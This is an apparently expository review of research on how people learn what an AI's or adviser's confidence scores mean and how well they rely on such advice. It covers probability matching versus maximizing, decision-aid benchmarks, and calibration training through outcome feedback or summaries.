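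The fitted values also give a rough idea of how much people improved. Suppose a person with the standard AI says "right" exactly as often as their perceived accuracy implies. With the average values from the first trial, they would say "right" for 76% of the AI's right answers and 51% of its wrong ones, and 62% of their predictions would be correct. With the values from the last trial, they would say "right" for 91% of the right answers and 13% of the wrong ones, and 89% of their predictions would be correct. The sensitivity measure d′ would rise from about 0.7 to about 2.5. Someone who had learned only that scores above 50% mean "right", and always acted on it, would have been correct 98% of the time.

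This signal was easier to use than those real systems provide. The two bell curves lay four standard deviations apart, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.998. When ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra estimated its chances on geometry conjectures, its AUC was 0.71, equivalent to bell curves about 0.8 standard deviations apart. With that much overlap, even a person who knew the best cutoff would be correct only about 65% of the time if half the answers were right. People would also learn much less from each outcome about what the score means. Fifty trials were enough for a strong signal but may not be enough for a weak one.

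### Right and wrong answers count differently

Li and Steyvers let the learning rates differ depending on whether the AI had just been right or wrong. The estimated rates were very unequal for two of the AIs.

| AI | Intercept, after a right answer | Intercept, after a wrong answer | Slope, after a right answer | Slope, after a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
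| Underconfident | 0.51 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.49 |

People who used the overconfident AI changed their baseline trust more after its mistakes, while people who used the underconfident AI changed it more after its successes. The slope showed the opposite pattern. With the standard and reversed AIs, the rates after successes and mistakes were more similar.

Li and Steyvers interpret this as a sensible strategy in which people learn most from the outcomes that reveal the AI's bias. A confident mistake is the best evidence of overconfidence, and a hesitant success is the best evidence of underconfidence. This explanation fits the intercepts well, but it leaves unclear how people could know which outcomes to concentrate on, since nothing distinguishes a biased AI from an unbiased one on the first trial. Either participants adjusted their learning rates along the way, or the unequal rates partly reflect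 something else about the model.

The estimated learning rate of 0.05 for the slope may reflect where the scores happened to lie more than how people learn. Each update changes the slope in proportion to the score in log odds, which is zero at 50%. Participants put the overconfident AI's midpoint at about 66%, and if they were roughly right, its wrong answers had scores near 42% and its right answers near 84%. Wrong answers with scores so close to 50% could hardly have moved the slope at any learning rate, so the data contain little information about that rate. For the underconfident AI, the same problem would apply to the right answers, whose scores would have been near 50%.

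### Why the reversed score defeated so many

Scores that point the wrong way are as informative as scores that point the right way, so a participant who noticed the reversal could have predicted the outcomes as well as the users of the standard AI. The 44% who never noticed it had an average slope of 0.01 on the last trial, which means they treated the score as worthless rather than continuing to trust high scores. They had started with a positive slope like everyone else, and they stopped relying on the score without learning to read it in reverse.

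The two groups differed almost entirely in how fast their slopes changed. After the AI was right, the slope's learning rate was 0.14 for learners and 0.04 for non-learners. After it was wrong, the rates were 0.50 and 0.015. The learning rates for the intercept, which reflects overall trust in the AI, did not reliably differ. Non-learners were therefore still adjusting their overall trust, but this couldn't help them because the AI was right half the time regardless of how much they trusted it. If the group's final slope of −1.2 is a simple average that includes the non-learners, the learners ended at about −2.1, which is fairly close in size to the 2.8 that others reached when higher confidence meant the AI was more likely to be right.

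*Memory, perceptual, and motor costs affect the strength of categorical encoding* cites an estimate that people consider a rising straight line about ten times more likely than a falling one before they see any data. Suppose a user is deciding between taking the score at face value and reading it backwards, so that 73% means a 27% chance of being right. Each typical trial with the reversed AI, such as a wrong answer at 73%, favours the second reading by 2.7 to 1. Three such trials favour it by 20 to 1, which should outweigh initial odds of 10 to 1 against it. Someone who began at 1,000 to 1 against it would need seven.

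Most of the 50 trials gave evidence that the score was reversed, so the non-learners did not lack evidence. It seems more likely that they never considered the reversed reading, or dropped it after an exception. The name of the cue may have made this worse. However, people did gradually adjust to misleading labels in the experiments that Busemeyer and colleagues review, so some of the 44% who didn't learn might have succeeded with more trials. Few designers would deliberately build an AI with a reversed score, but the result suggests that people's ability to correct a score has limits that don't depend on how much information it contains.

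### When people watch advisers without predicting

A similar experiment with human-like advisers had a less encouraging result. *Do humans recalibrate the confidence of advisers* (Stanciu and Fiser, 2022) showed 60 people the guesses of two supposed fellow participants about whether an image of an alien was on the left or the right. On each trial, each adviser marked an answer and a degree of confidence on a slider that ran from "I don't know" in the middle to "Definitely left" or "Definitely right" at the ends, with no number on the screen. After each of the 120 trials, participants saw where the alien was, and every 30 trials they also saw a summary of each adviser's accuracy and average confidence.

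Participants then placed 60 bets on the alien's location without seeing the images or any outcomes. The two advisers disagreed on every trial, so participants had to choose which to follow. In the main comparisons, the advisers were equally accurate, but one was calibrated and the other was underconfident or overconfident by about 15 points. A person who had learned this should add 15 points to an underconfident adviser's stated confidence, or subtract 15 from an overconfident one's, before comparing it with the calibrated adviser's.

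Participants who saw the cautious adviser should have followed the calibrated one only when it was at least 15 points more confident, but they switched to it when it was still about 4 points less confident. Those who saw the overconfident adviser switched when the two advisers were about equally confident, as they would if they took stated confidence at face value, although individuals varied widely. When asked whom they would work with again, 77% preferred the calibrated adviser to the equally accurate but cautious one.

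The task was not too hard. In another comparison, two advisers were equally confident but one was more accurate, and people favoured that adviser by about 13 points, close to the ideal 15. So they gave an adviser credit for being right more often, but when two advisers were equally accurate, they didn't see that the one who sounded less sure deserved the same credit at a lower level of confidence.

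Several differences could explain why participants did better in Li and Steyvers's study than in Stanciu and Fiser's. The most important is probably that Li and Steyvers's participants had to commit to a prediction on every trial and then saw whether it was right, while Stanciu and Fiser's only watched until the betting began and saw no outcomes after that. Stanciu and Fiser's participants also had to keep track of two advisers at once, and the advisers' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much less sharply than the AI's scores did. No one has varied these differences one at a time, so it is unclear which of them mattered.

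### When people have an opinion of their own

Li and Steyvers name as a limitation of their experiment that most users of an AI have some idea of the answer themselves. Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) studied this situation in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*. Their participants judged which way a cloud of dots was moving and rated their confidence from 0 to 100%. They then saw an artificial adviser's answer and confidence, gave a final answer and learned the correct one. Each participant worked with seven advisers for 54 trials each. Two of the advisers were as accurate as the participant, but one was on average 20 points more confident and the other 20 points less.

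To measure how well people used the advice, the researchers compared their final answers with those of a Bayesian model that had the same information. Participants adjusted for an adviser's general level of confidence, but much less than the model did, so advisers who sounded surer had more influence without being more accurate. Participants' final accuracy was only 3 or 4 percentage points below the model's with the more confident and less confident advisers, and only the gap for the less confident one was statistically reliable. The gap was larger with advisers who were better than the participants (12 points) or whose confidence separated right answers from wrong ones especially well (8 points).

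The participants gave their own opinion too much weight. The advisers were on average as accurate as the participants, so the two opinions deserved equal weight, but people moved only 36% of the way toward the adviser's answer. They also used the adviser's confidence much less than the model did, while they used their own almost as much as it did. In a second experiment, the researchers told 43 people each adviser's accuracy and average confidence before they began, along with their own. These participants came no closer to the model overall. Knowing how to correct a score and correcting it in each case seem to be separate skills, and Li and Steyvers's task required little of the second.

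A user's own confidence may also need correcting. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) uses the linear-in-log-odds model to relate people's stated probabilities to how often they came true. Three hundred novices judged the chance that pictures of white blood cells showed a sign of cancer. The average slope over the first 100 judgements was about 0.28, even though participants saw the right answer after each one. At that slope, things people called 90% likely happened only about 65% of the time. So the outcomes that teach people to correct an AI's confidence may do much less to correct their own. Someone who compares an AI's 80% with their own 90% needs to correct both numbers, but may know how to correct only the AI's.

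### Smooth updating and reported beliefs

In the linear-in-log-odds model, every outcome changes the user's beliefs at least a little, but people look much less responsive when they report their beliefs directly. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people used AI answers in ten trials each of grammar, travel planning and questions about pictures. After learning whether the AI had been right, participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right in future. The rating covered the AI's answers in general, not those at a particular confidence score. In 67.3% of the 7,200 trials, the rating didn't change.

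On average, ratings moved about half as far as they would have under the counting rule from research on automated aids. The ratings that did change moved about 95% as far. Biswas and colleagues warn against concluding from this second figure that people learn almost perfectly whenever they learn at all, because it excludes every trial in which the rating stayed the same. An unchanged rating also does not prove that the person learned nothing, since people round their answers and may not bother to move a slider by two points. Ratings were more likely to change when the outcome was further from what the person had expected, as a delta rule also predicts.

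The worked example above may make learning look more gradual than it is. Li and Steyvers inferred their participants' beliefs from a series of right-or-wrong predictions, and a smooth curve can fit such data even if each person's beliefs stay the same for several trials and then jump. The model's averages describe how much people had learned after 50 trials better than they describe how anyone's beliefs changed after a particular mistake.

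### Rarer mistakes and later outcomes

Li and Steyvers's participants saw each outcome immediately and finished in a single session, so they had no chance to forget what they had learned and never had to connect an outcome with a score from weeks earlier. Li and Steyvers expect learning to be harder when outcomes come late or not at all.

The AI's accuracy of 50% also made learning easier than it would be with most systems people choose to use. Participants saw about 25 right and 25 wrong answers, which is the ideal mix for learning how confidence scores differ between the two. An AI that is right 95% of the time makes two or three mistakes in 50 answers, so its user would need about 500 answers to see 25 mistakes.

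## From a learned probability to a choice

A user who has learned exactly how often an AI is right at each score still has to decide what to do with each answer. Suppose answers with a high score are right 90% of the time and answers with a low score 60% of the time, and the user must predict from the score alone whether each answer is right. The best policy is to predict "right" every time, because even the low-score answers are right more often than not. This is *maximizing*, always choosing the option that is more likely to be right. *Probability matching* is choosing an option as often as it is right, which here means predicting "right" for 90% of the high-score answers and 60% of the low-score ones.

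| Chance the AI is right | Maximizer's correct predictions | Matcher's correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% |
| 60% | 60% | 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% |
| Both, equally often | 75% | 67% |

The two users know the same things, but the matcher gets 8 fewer predictions right out of every 100. When the likelier option has a chance p of being right, a matcher picks the other option in a share 1 − p of cases. Each of those picks lowers the chance of being right by 2p − 1, so overall accuracy falls by (1 − p)(2p − 1). The loss is 8 percentage points when p is 60% or 90%, peaks at 12.5 points when p is 75%, and is about 1 point when p is 99%.

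### Guessing the colours of marbles

People often match their guesses to the odds even when the odds are clear and money is at stake. In *Probability matching in choice under uncertainty*, Koehler and James (2009) had 120 students guess the colours of marbles drawn from a computerized bag. Half the students first watched 40 draws, 30 green and 10 red, while the other half only read the totals. All then guessed the next 20 draws for 50 cents per correct guess, without seeing the results. Some guessed one draw at a time, and others said how many of the 20 they would call green. At the sample's odds, a student who always guessed green could expect to earn $7.50, while one who matched by guessing green 15 times could expect $6.25.

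Afterwards the students estimated the share of green marbles, and their average answer was 70%, so most had a good idea of the odds. Koehler and James could therefore compare each student's guesses with that student's own belief:

choice index = (C − E) ÷ (1 − E)

Here C is the share of green guesses and E is the student's estimate of the share of green marbles. A matcher scores 0 and a maximizer scores 1. Of the 102 students in the analysis, 46 scored exactly 0 and 14 scored exactly 1, and the average score was 0.12. In a close replication with hypothetical pay, 46 students matched exactly and 11 maximized.

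### Why people match

One explanation is that people are looking for a pattern. If the colours came in a fixed order, someone who worked it out would get every guess right, and so would guess green as often as it appeared. Koehler and James (2014), in *Probability Matching, Fast and Slow*, review the evidence for this explanation, including a 2008 experiment by Gaissmaier and Schooler. People who had matched during a random sequence were better than maximizers at spotting a real pattern introduced later.

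The marble experiment tested the same idea. Students who read only the totals had no sequence in which to find a pattern, and students who stated only a number of green guesses had no way to use one. These students matched as much as everyone else. Koehler and James also point out that a person can keep guessing green while watching for a pattern, so searching for one doesn't require matching.

Searching for patterns may matter more when people learn the odds from experience. Schulze, Plonsky and Teodorescu (2023), in *Cognitive limitation or sophistication?*, gave people several tasks of that kind, along with tests of cognitive ability. People who matched when there was no pattern tended to be good at finding patterns when they existed. Matching had no credible association with thinking style, intelligence or memory capacity. AI users also have better reasons to look for patterns than people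 drawing marbles, because an AI's mistakes may well cluster on certain types of question.

Another explanation is that people match without thinking it through. In the marble experiment, 18 of the 46 exact matchers ranked maximizing above matching once they saw both strategies described. In a later game with coins under cups, which Koehler and James describe in their review, students who compared the two strategies before playing were more likely to maximize. Those who maximized also tended to do better on a short test of whether people question their first answer. That conflicts with what Schulze and colleagues found about thinking style, but the cups game gave players the odds at the start and no results until the end.

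Instructions that encourage careful thought also help. Kogler and Kühberger asked people to guess the colours of cards. When the task resembled a lottery, 15% maximized, compared with 43% when the researchers presented it as a test of statistical skill and advised people to reconsider their first guesses.

Koehler and James argue that matching comes to mind easily because people form an expectation about the whole series of outcomes. Someone who hears that a ten-sided die has seven green sides and three red ones expects seven greens in ten rolls, and so thinks of guessing green seven times. If so, people should match less when they don't think of their choices as a series. Koehler and James had students play either one game ten times or ten superficially different games, all with the same 70% and 30% odds. Among students who repeated one game, 38% matched exactly and 44% maximized. Among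 those who played ten different games, 3% matched and 70% maximized.

With practice, people move toward maximizing (always choosing the more likely option), but slowly. In experiments by Shanks, Tunney and McCarthy, participants learned after every 50 trials how many predictions they had got right and how many an optimal strategy would have got right. Only 6 of 16 people maximized for 50 trials in a row within 300 trials, and 8 of 12 did so within 1,800. Newell and Rakow found that outcome feedback pushed people toward maximizing even when they knew the exact odds from the start and so learned nothing new about the probabilities. In such tasks, feedback helps people who first make their own predictions, but not those who only watch outcomes.

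None of these games involved an AI. But Bartlett and McCarley, psychologists who study automated aids, cite earlier studies in which operators who could not check an alarm also responded to it about as often as it was right.

### A good aid and a person with an opinion

A user who can also judge the case has to combine their own judgment with the AI's. *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) compared how people do this with seven mathematical models of the process. Participants judged whether an image had more orange or more blue dots, sometimes alone and sometimes with an automated aid that was right 93% of the time. They knew the aid's accuracy and saw whether they were right after every image. Each person did 100 aided and 100 unaided trials after practising both ways.

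In two of the three experiments, the aid gave its answer with a rating, such as "Orange 2.14". The rating showed the strength of the aid's evidence, not a confidence percentage, and participants knew only that higher ratings meant the aid was more likely to be right. Given how the researchers generated the ratings and the equal numbers of orange and blue images, a rating of 0.2 meant about a 65% chance of being right, 1 meant 95%, and 2.14 meant 99.8%. In the other experiment, the aid answered "orange" or "blue" without a rating.

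The researchers measured accuracy with d′, treating orange as the signal. The hit rate (HR) is the share of orange images a person calls orange, and the false alarm rate (FAR) is the share of blue images a person calls orange. In the *coin-flip* model, the person settles every disagreement with the aid at random, so the team's rates are the averages of the two partners' rates:

HR = 0.5 × (HR of person + HR of aid)

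FAR = 0.5 × (FAR of person + FAR of aid)

In the *probability-matching* model, the person defers to the aid in a share R of disagreements, where R is the aid's overall reliability, here 0.93:

HR = R × HR of aid + (1 − R) × HR of person

FAR = R × FAR of aid + (1 − R) × FAR of person

In the *optimal-weighting* model, the person averages the strength of their own evidence and the aid's, giving more weight to the better judge. If the two make independent errors, the result is

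d′ = √(d′ of person² + d′ of aid²)

A person with a d′ of 2, about the participants' level without help, and no bias toward either colour has a hit rate of 0.84 and a false alarm rate of 0.16. The aid has a d′ of 3, with rates of 0.93 and 0.07. Flipping coins gives the team rates of 0.89 and 0.11, for a d′ of 2.42 and correct answers on 89% of images. Probability matching gives rates of 0.927 and 0.073, for a d′ of 2.90 and 93% correct. Optimal weighting gives a d′ of 3.61 and 96% correct.

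The table lists all seven models. The last column shows the gap Bartlett and McCarley found between each model's predicted d′ and their participants' actual d′, pooled over the three experiments.

| Model | What the person does | d′ in the example | Prediction minus actual d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | Averages both sets of evidence, with more weight on the better judge | 3.61 | +1.00 |
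| Uniform weighting | Averages both sets of evidence equally | 3.54 | +0.92 |
| Contingent criterion, at its best | Demands less evidence for the colour the aid names | 3.27 | +0.69 |
| No/no | Answers "blue" only if both say blue | 3.09 | +0.46 |
| Best decides | Leaves every decision to the better judge | 3.00 | +0.29 |
| Probability matching | Defers in 93% of disagreements | 2.90 | +0.11 |
| Coin flip | Defers in half of disagreements | 2.42 | −0.27 |

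The participants came closest to the two least efficient models. The aid raised their accuracy from about 84% to about 90%, but they would have done better by copying its answer every time.

The ratings made no detectable difference. The aid raised d′ by 0.48 with ratings, 0.55 without them, and 0.58 when participants had ratings and also earned points for correct answers. Participants could, for example, have deferred to the aid when its rating was high and relied on their own judgment when it was low, but there was little sign that anyone did.

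In Li and Steyvers's 2025 experiment with coloured dots, by contrast, people's final accuracy rose when the AI's score better separated right answers from wrong ones. Their participants saw a score from 0 to 100, which is easier to read than "2.14". Their AI was also wrong far more often, so the score mattered on many more trials. Several earlier studies found that graded alarms had a benefit over simple yes-or-no alarms, but others did not.

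### How often to defer, and when

Probability matching predicted participants' accuracy fairly well, but they don't seem to have been matching. Someone who defers in 93% of disagreements leans very strongly toward the colour the aid names. The participants leaned much less than that, and about half as much as would have been ideal. Two accounts fitted the data equally well. In one, people require less evidence for the colour the aid names, but don't lower the requirement enough. In the other, each person defers at random in a fixed share of disagreements, and across people every share from 0 to 1 is about equally common. Bartlett and McCarley prefer the first account, because people in other tasks are also slow to adjust how much evidence they require.

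Under the random account, people are as likely to overrule the aid when their own impression is faint as when it is strong, which would lower their accuracy. The person in the example, with a d′ of 2, would disagree with the aid on about 20% of images. With an aid that answers only "orange" or "blue", they should keep their own answer in about one in six of those disagreements, when their impression is strongest, and they would then be right about 73% of the time. If they chose at random when to keep their own answer, they would be right only 28% of the time.

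*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates how often people defer to an AI from how well they choose when to defer. It defines a person's reliance level as the share of disagreements in which they end up with the AI's answer, then calculates the score an ideal decision-maker would get at that same reliance level. If this constrained ideal scores lower than an unconstrained one, the person follows the AI too often or too rarely. Any gap between the person's score and the constrained ideal's comes from following the AI in the wrong cases.

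The earlier example shows why the separation is useful. A user who follows the invented AI A only when its confidence is 90% gets 160 of 200 questions right. If the user's errors are independent of the AI's, this user follows the AI in 34 of their 80 disagreements. A user with the same reliance level who picks the 34 disagreements at random gets only about 144 right, compared with 140 with no AI.

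### Better aids and larger losses

In *Leaving money on the table* (2025), 127 people did a detection task with and without a diagnostic aid, while the researchers varied the difficulty of the task and the reliability of the aid. People always fell short of the ideal, but they fell furthest short when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. They did not increase their dependence on the aid enough as it improved or as they needed it more.

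Giving the aid too little weight loses more accuracy when the aid is better. A person with a d′ of 2 is right 84% of the time alone. Combining their judgment with an aid that is right 60% of the time could raise that to 85% at best, so ignoring the aid loses about one point. An aid that is right 96% of the time could raise it to 98%, so ignoring it loses 14 points.

The same inefficiency appears in other tasks. *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024) tested people who matched faces with an automated aid. Their performance again came closest to the least efficient models in the comparison.

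People can also respond to an AI's reliability for one kind of advice and not another. In *Knowing When to Pass* (Elder et al., 2022), participants decided whether to bet on their team in a series of basketball games, and their pay depended on the results. Some had no AI, some had recommendations from a less reliable AI, and some had recommendations from a more reliable one. The study varied the AI's overall reliability, not the confidence of single recommendations. The recommendations improved people's decisions, although people gave them too little weight. Those with the more reliable AI were more accurate and followed its advice to pass more often, but they were no more likely to follow its advice to bet. Probability matching described only how often people followed the less reliable AI's advice to bet.

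The pay in that experiment rewarded taking risks, so choosing the likelier outcome was not necessarily the best policy. Someone who stands to win G or lose L should bet whenever the chance of winning is above L ÷ (G + L). If a win pays twice what a loss costs, that threshold is one third, so a bet with a 40% chance of winning is worth taking. Making that bet does not mean the person expects to win.

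### Reading beliefs from choices

Researchers who want to know what people have learned about an AI's scores face the same difficulty. With the calibration error that Li and Steyvers calculated for people, which is based on how often they judge the AI to be right, a perfect maximizer looks miscalibrated. Suppose two people know exactly what the scores of an AI like A mean, and both predict whether its answers are right:

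| | Says "right" at 90% | Says "right" at 60% | Correct predictions | Measured calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizer | 100% of the time | 100% of the time | 75% | 25 points |
| Matcher | 90% of the time | 60% of the time | 67% | 0 points |

The person who makes the better predictions gets the worse calibration score. If someone always predicts the more likely outcome, their measured calibration error equals the share of predictions they get wrong, because at every score both equal the chance of the less likely outcome. This matters little in Li and Steyvers's task, where an ideal observer would be wrong only 3% of the time. But if the scores were as weak as ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra's on the geometry conjectures, and the AI were right half the time, someone who used the scores perfectly would show a calibration error of about 35 points.

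The learning model that Li and Steyvers fitted to their data has a related problem. It treats each judgement as a random draw from the person's belief, so that someone with a perceived accuracy of 70% says "right" with a probability of 0.7. In other words, it assumes probability matching. One can see what follows from this by adding a number θ (theta) for how decisively people act on their beliefs:

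log odds of saying "right" = θ × L(perceived accuracy) = θb + θw × L(score)

A θ of 1 is probability matching, a very large θ is maximizing, and a θ below 1 describes someone who answers more randomly than their beliefs warrant. At any given point in the experiment, the choices determine only the products θb and θw, not the intercept b and the slope w separately. A fitted slope of 2.8 could come from a matcher whose belief has a slope of 2.8, a more decisive person (θ = 2) whose belief has a slope of 1.4, or a more random one (θ = 0.5) whose belief has a slope of 5.6. If the intercept is zero, these three people would think that an answer with a score of 70% had a 91%, 77% or 99% chance of being right, respectively.

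Some of Li and Steyvers's conclusions hold despite this problem. The score at which a person gives the AI an even chance depends on the ratio of b to w, so θ cancels out. People therefore did learn to put this point higher for the overconfident AI than for the underconfident one. A change in decisiveness also can't reverse the sign of a slope or an intercept, and the intercept for the overconfident AI went from positive to negative. The growth of the slope over the 50 trials is harder to interpret. People tend to move toward maximizing as they get feedback, so some of that growth may reflect more decisive choices rather than a better understanding of the scores.

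People's choices reveal less about their beliefs when they choose well. DiBerardino and Anderson (2025) make this point in *Explaining Human Choices with Simple Vector Representations*, using a game of hide-and-seek in which players looked for a child in a house with up to seven rooms. Each room displayed the chance that the child was there, so players had nothing to learn or remember. Their choices were still a mixture of matching and maximizing, in proportions that varied from person to person. If everyone had maximized, the choices would have shown which room people thought likeliest but not how they rated the others.

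Researchers can address this by asking people what they believe as well as what they choose, as Koehler and James did with the marbles. But people's beliefs may change while their ratings stay the same, as with the ratings that Biswas and colleagues studied. The wording of the question can also change the choices that follow. In another experiment that Koehler and James describe, some students first said how many times they expected each colour in ten rolls of a die, and others first said which colour was more likely on a single roll. The students who had thought about all ten rolls matched more and maximized less. If AI users respond in the same way, asking them how many of an AI's next ten answers will be right could show what they believe but also lead them to make worse choices.

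## Single outcomes compared with summaries of accuracy

A user can learn how often an AI is right when it reports 90% confidence by seeing whether each answer turns out right, or by reading a summary such as "when the AI said 90%, it was right 70% of the time". A user who sees only single outcomes has to keep count, and it takes a long time to see many cases.

The standard error of an observed accuracy, its typical distance from the true one, is

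standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the AI's true accuracy at a confidence level and n is the number of answers the user has seen there. If 50 answers spread evenly over ten levels, each level gets five. Where the AI is right 70% of the time, the standard error is then √(0.21 ÷ 5), or about 20 percentage points. All five answers will be right about one time in six, and two or fewer will be right about as often. Two users of the same AI could therefore come away with opposite views of the same score.

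| Answers at each level | Answers in total | Standard error at 70% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 20 points |
| 21 | 210 | 10 points |
| 84 | 840 | 5 points |

### Why a smooth mapping needs fewer outcomes

These figures apply to someone who learns each confidence level separately. Participants in Li and Steyvers's 50-trial experiment saw scores rounded to the nearest 10%, so they had about five outcomes per level. Half finished within about nine minutes. Participants still learned a great deal, which makes sense if they assumed that accuracy changes smoothly with the score.

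A user who assumes that accuracy follows a straight line across the ten levels has to estimate only two numbers, the line's height and its slope, and every outcome helps estimate both. If the noise is equal at every level, the standard error after 50 outcomes is about 6 points in the middle of the scale and 12 points at the ends, and the typical error over the whole scale is about 9 points. Someone learning the levels one by one would need 250 outcomes to do as well, because they have to estimate ten numbers instead of two.

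Fitting a line reduces the practice a user needs only if accuracy rises roughly in a straight line with the confidence score. For example, an AI might be right 60%, 70% and 80% of the time when its scores are 60%, 70% and 80%, but only 70% of the time when its score is 90%, because its most confident answers include some persistent errors. A user who fits a line will overestimate the accuracy of the 90% answers, and more practice won't correct this. A summary of accuracy at each score would show the dip immediately.

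A summary can also use data the user didn't collect. A developer who has tested 2,000 answers, 200 at each confidence level, can report the accuracy at each level with a standard error of about 3 points before the user has seen any answers. A summary of the user's own first 50 answers saves the user from having to remember the outcomes, but it adds no evidence, so "right 3 times out of 5" is still weak. A developer's summary describes accuracy on the developer's test questions, which may differ from the user's. For a system like Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, whose scores mean different things on different types of question, one table could be accurate on average but wrong for a particular user.

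### The missing experiment

No experiment seems to have compared people who learn an AI's confidence scores from single outcomes with people who learn the same scores from a summary. The closest studies vary something else or combine several kinds of feedback. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) compared four ways of presenting an AI's uncertainty, and people followed wrong advice too often with all four. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), some participants read during practice whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident, but they also saw which answers were right and how accurate the AI was overall. That design does not separate the effects of the three kinds of information.

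Zonca and colleagues told people each artificial adviser's accuracy and average confidence at the start, but this did not bring their use of the advice any closer to the ideal. These were overall figures, and a person can know that an adviser is 20 points too confident on average without knowing how often it is right when it reports 90% confidence.

Most research on feedback formats concerns people's confidence in their own answers. Confidence is compared with accuracy in the same way for an AI's scores, but users have to learn how often the AI is right when it shows a given score, rather than how often they are right when they feel certain. The results may therefore not hold for AI users.

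### Summaries of people's own accuracy

*Training for calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) provides the classic evidence that summaries work. Participants answered 200 general-knowledge questions in each of 11 sessions and stated how likely each answer was to be right. After each session, they received detailed feedback on their calibration. The researchers never told them the correct answer to any question, so they learned from summaries alone.

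The participants learned a good deal, almost all of it after the first summary. A second experiment with three sessions showed the same pattern. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks but not to two others. About a third of the participants seemed to use probabilities well on some tasks before any training.

The size of the sessions helps explain the sudden gain. A summary of 200 answers can measure a person's overall overconfidence to within about 3 points, so one round may have given people most of what there was to learn. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) thought people had made simple adjustments to the size of the probabilities they reported. That resembles moving the intercept or slope of a line, which takes far less evidence than learning what each confidence level means.

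Lichtenstein and Fischhoff retested 15 of the trained people three months to a year later for *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* (1980). They compared this group with 12 untrained people and eight experts. The experts were psychologists and assistants who had worked on probability judgement, and they included Lichtenstein and Fischhoff. Everyone answered 500 questions, such as which of two cities has more people.

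| Group | Right answers | Average overconfidence | Calibration error (mean squared) | Share of answers given at 100% | Accuracy of those answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68% | +6 points | 0.0118 | 22% | 85% |
| Trained | 67% | −3 points | 0.0055 | 10% | 96% |
| Experts | 75% | −7 points | 0.0100 | 8% | 97% |

The squared errors correspond to typical gaps between confidence and accuracy of about 7 points for the trained group and 11 for the untrained group. The experts knew from the literature that people are usually overconfident, and they overcorrected. People can learn from a general warning which way to adjust, but not by how much. A notice that "this AI tends to be overconfident" would have the same problem.

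Lichtenstein and Fischhoff doubted that the trained group had become better at judging their own certainty. All three groups were too confident on hard questions relative to easy ones. When questions became easier, the trained group's confidence rose only 30% as much as their accuracy, compared with 37% for the untrained group. The test was also about as hard as the last round of training, so lowering their confidence by a fixed amount worked well. On a much easier test, the same adjustment would have left them underconfident.

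### Why outcomes teach so little about one's own confidence

Feedback on single outcomes has worked less well. In *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect*, Sieck and Arkes (2005) asked students to play lawyers predicting whether prospective jurors favoured allowing terminally ill patients to end their lives. The "jurors" were real survey respondents. For each one, the students saw five facts, such as age and religious attendance, then chose an answer and stated their confidence from 50% to 100%.

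In the first experiment, 114 students judged 120 jurors, with some students learning each juror's real view and others not. All of them then judged 60 more jurors without feedback. Outcome feedback did not reliably change their accuracy or confidence on the final 60. Students who had received it were overconfident by 11 to 13 points, compared with 12 to 15 points for those who had not.

Some evidence suggests that people can become well calibrated from single outcomes. Sieck and Arkes describe a study in which bridge experts, who learn the result of every hand, judged their chances extremely well. In another study they describe, people who had studied 240 fictitious patients were better calibrated than people who had studied 80. But the bridge experts had years of practice, and those who studied more patients became better calibrated because their diagnoses improved while their confidence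 stayed about the same.

Giving people a score after each answer, instead of just the outcome, may not help. *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration* (Martin and Mandel, 2025) reports two experiments, with 610 and 871 people, in which feedback from a formula that awards points for stated probabilities did not improve calibration. Points show people how well they did, but not whether to raise or lower their confidence. In an experiment by Stone and Opel (2000), feedback on people's own performance reduced their overconfidence, while teaching them about the subject improved their discrimination but made them more overconfident.

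A result from Sieck and Arkes's first experiment suggests that people learn something from outcomes but fail to apply it. Some students could look at a statistical equation's predictions, and at the end they estimated how often they had been right when they disagreed with it. Those who had seen outcomes estimated 49%, and those who had not estimated 61%. The true figure was about 25% in both groups, so seeing outcomes had moved the estimate in the right direction. Yet the two groups were almost equally confident in their individual answers. Sieck and Arkes suggest that people judging a single case, such as a devout churchgoer who never drinks, have a persuasive theory about that person, and that this theory outweighs what they know about their average accuracy.

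An AI's score comes without such a theory, at least when the user can't judge the case. This may be why Li and Steyvers's participants could learn to correct an AI's scores after seeing 50 outcomes, while people often fail to correct their own confidence after 100 or more. But no study has compared how the same people learn to correct an AI's scores and their own confidence, and the scores Li and Steyvers used separated right from wrong answers unusually well. Outcomes can also teach people how reliable an AI assistant is when it gives no numeric scores. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people adjusted to an assistant's track record when they saw the right answer after each trial but not when they didn't.

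### Summaries and the use of a decision aid

Sieck and Arkes wanted to reduce overconfidence because they suspected that it kept people from using good advice. Their equation classified 74% of the test jurors correctly, compared with about 61% for students without it. It displayed its choice and the probability that the choice was right, as an AI with a confidence score does now. Students had to click to see this information, and most often didn't.

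In the second experiment, some of the 148 participants saw a bar chart after 120 trials that compared their average confidence with their accuracy, both overall and separately for cases where they had agreed and disagreed with the equation. The chart had no detectable effect. Other participants had to stop every 40 trials and say whether they had been right at least half the time when they disagreed with the equation. They consulted the equation more often afterwards but were just as overconfident.

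The third experiment made the summary harder to ignore. After 60 trials without outcomes, students in one group saw the chart, then had to enter their average confidence and accuracy from memory, along with the direction and size of the correction they needed. The equation became available only after that. The table shows the final 60 trials.

| | No summary | Summary plus questions |
|---|---|---|
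| Looked at the equation's prediction | 48% of trials | 68% of trials |
| Gave the same answer as the equation | 78% | 87% |
| Gave the right answer | 64% | 68% |
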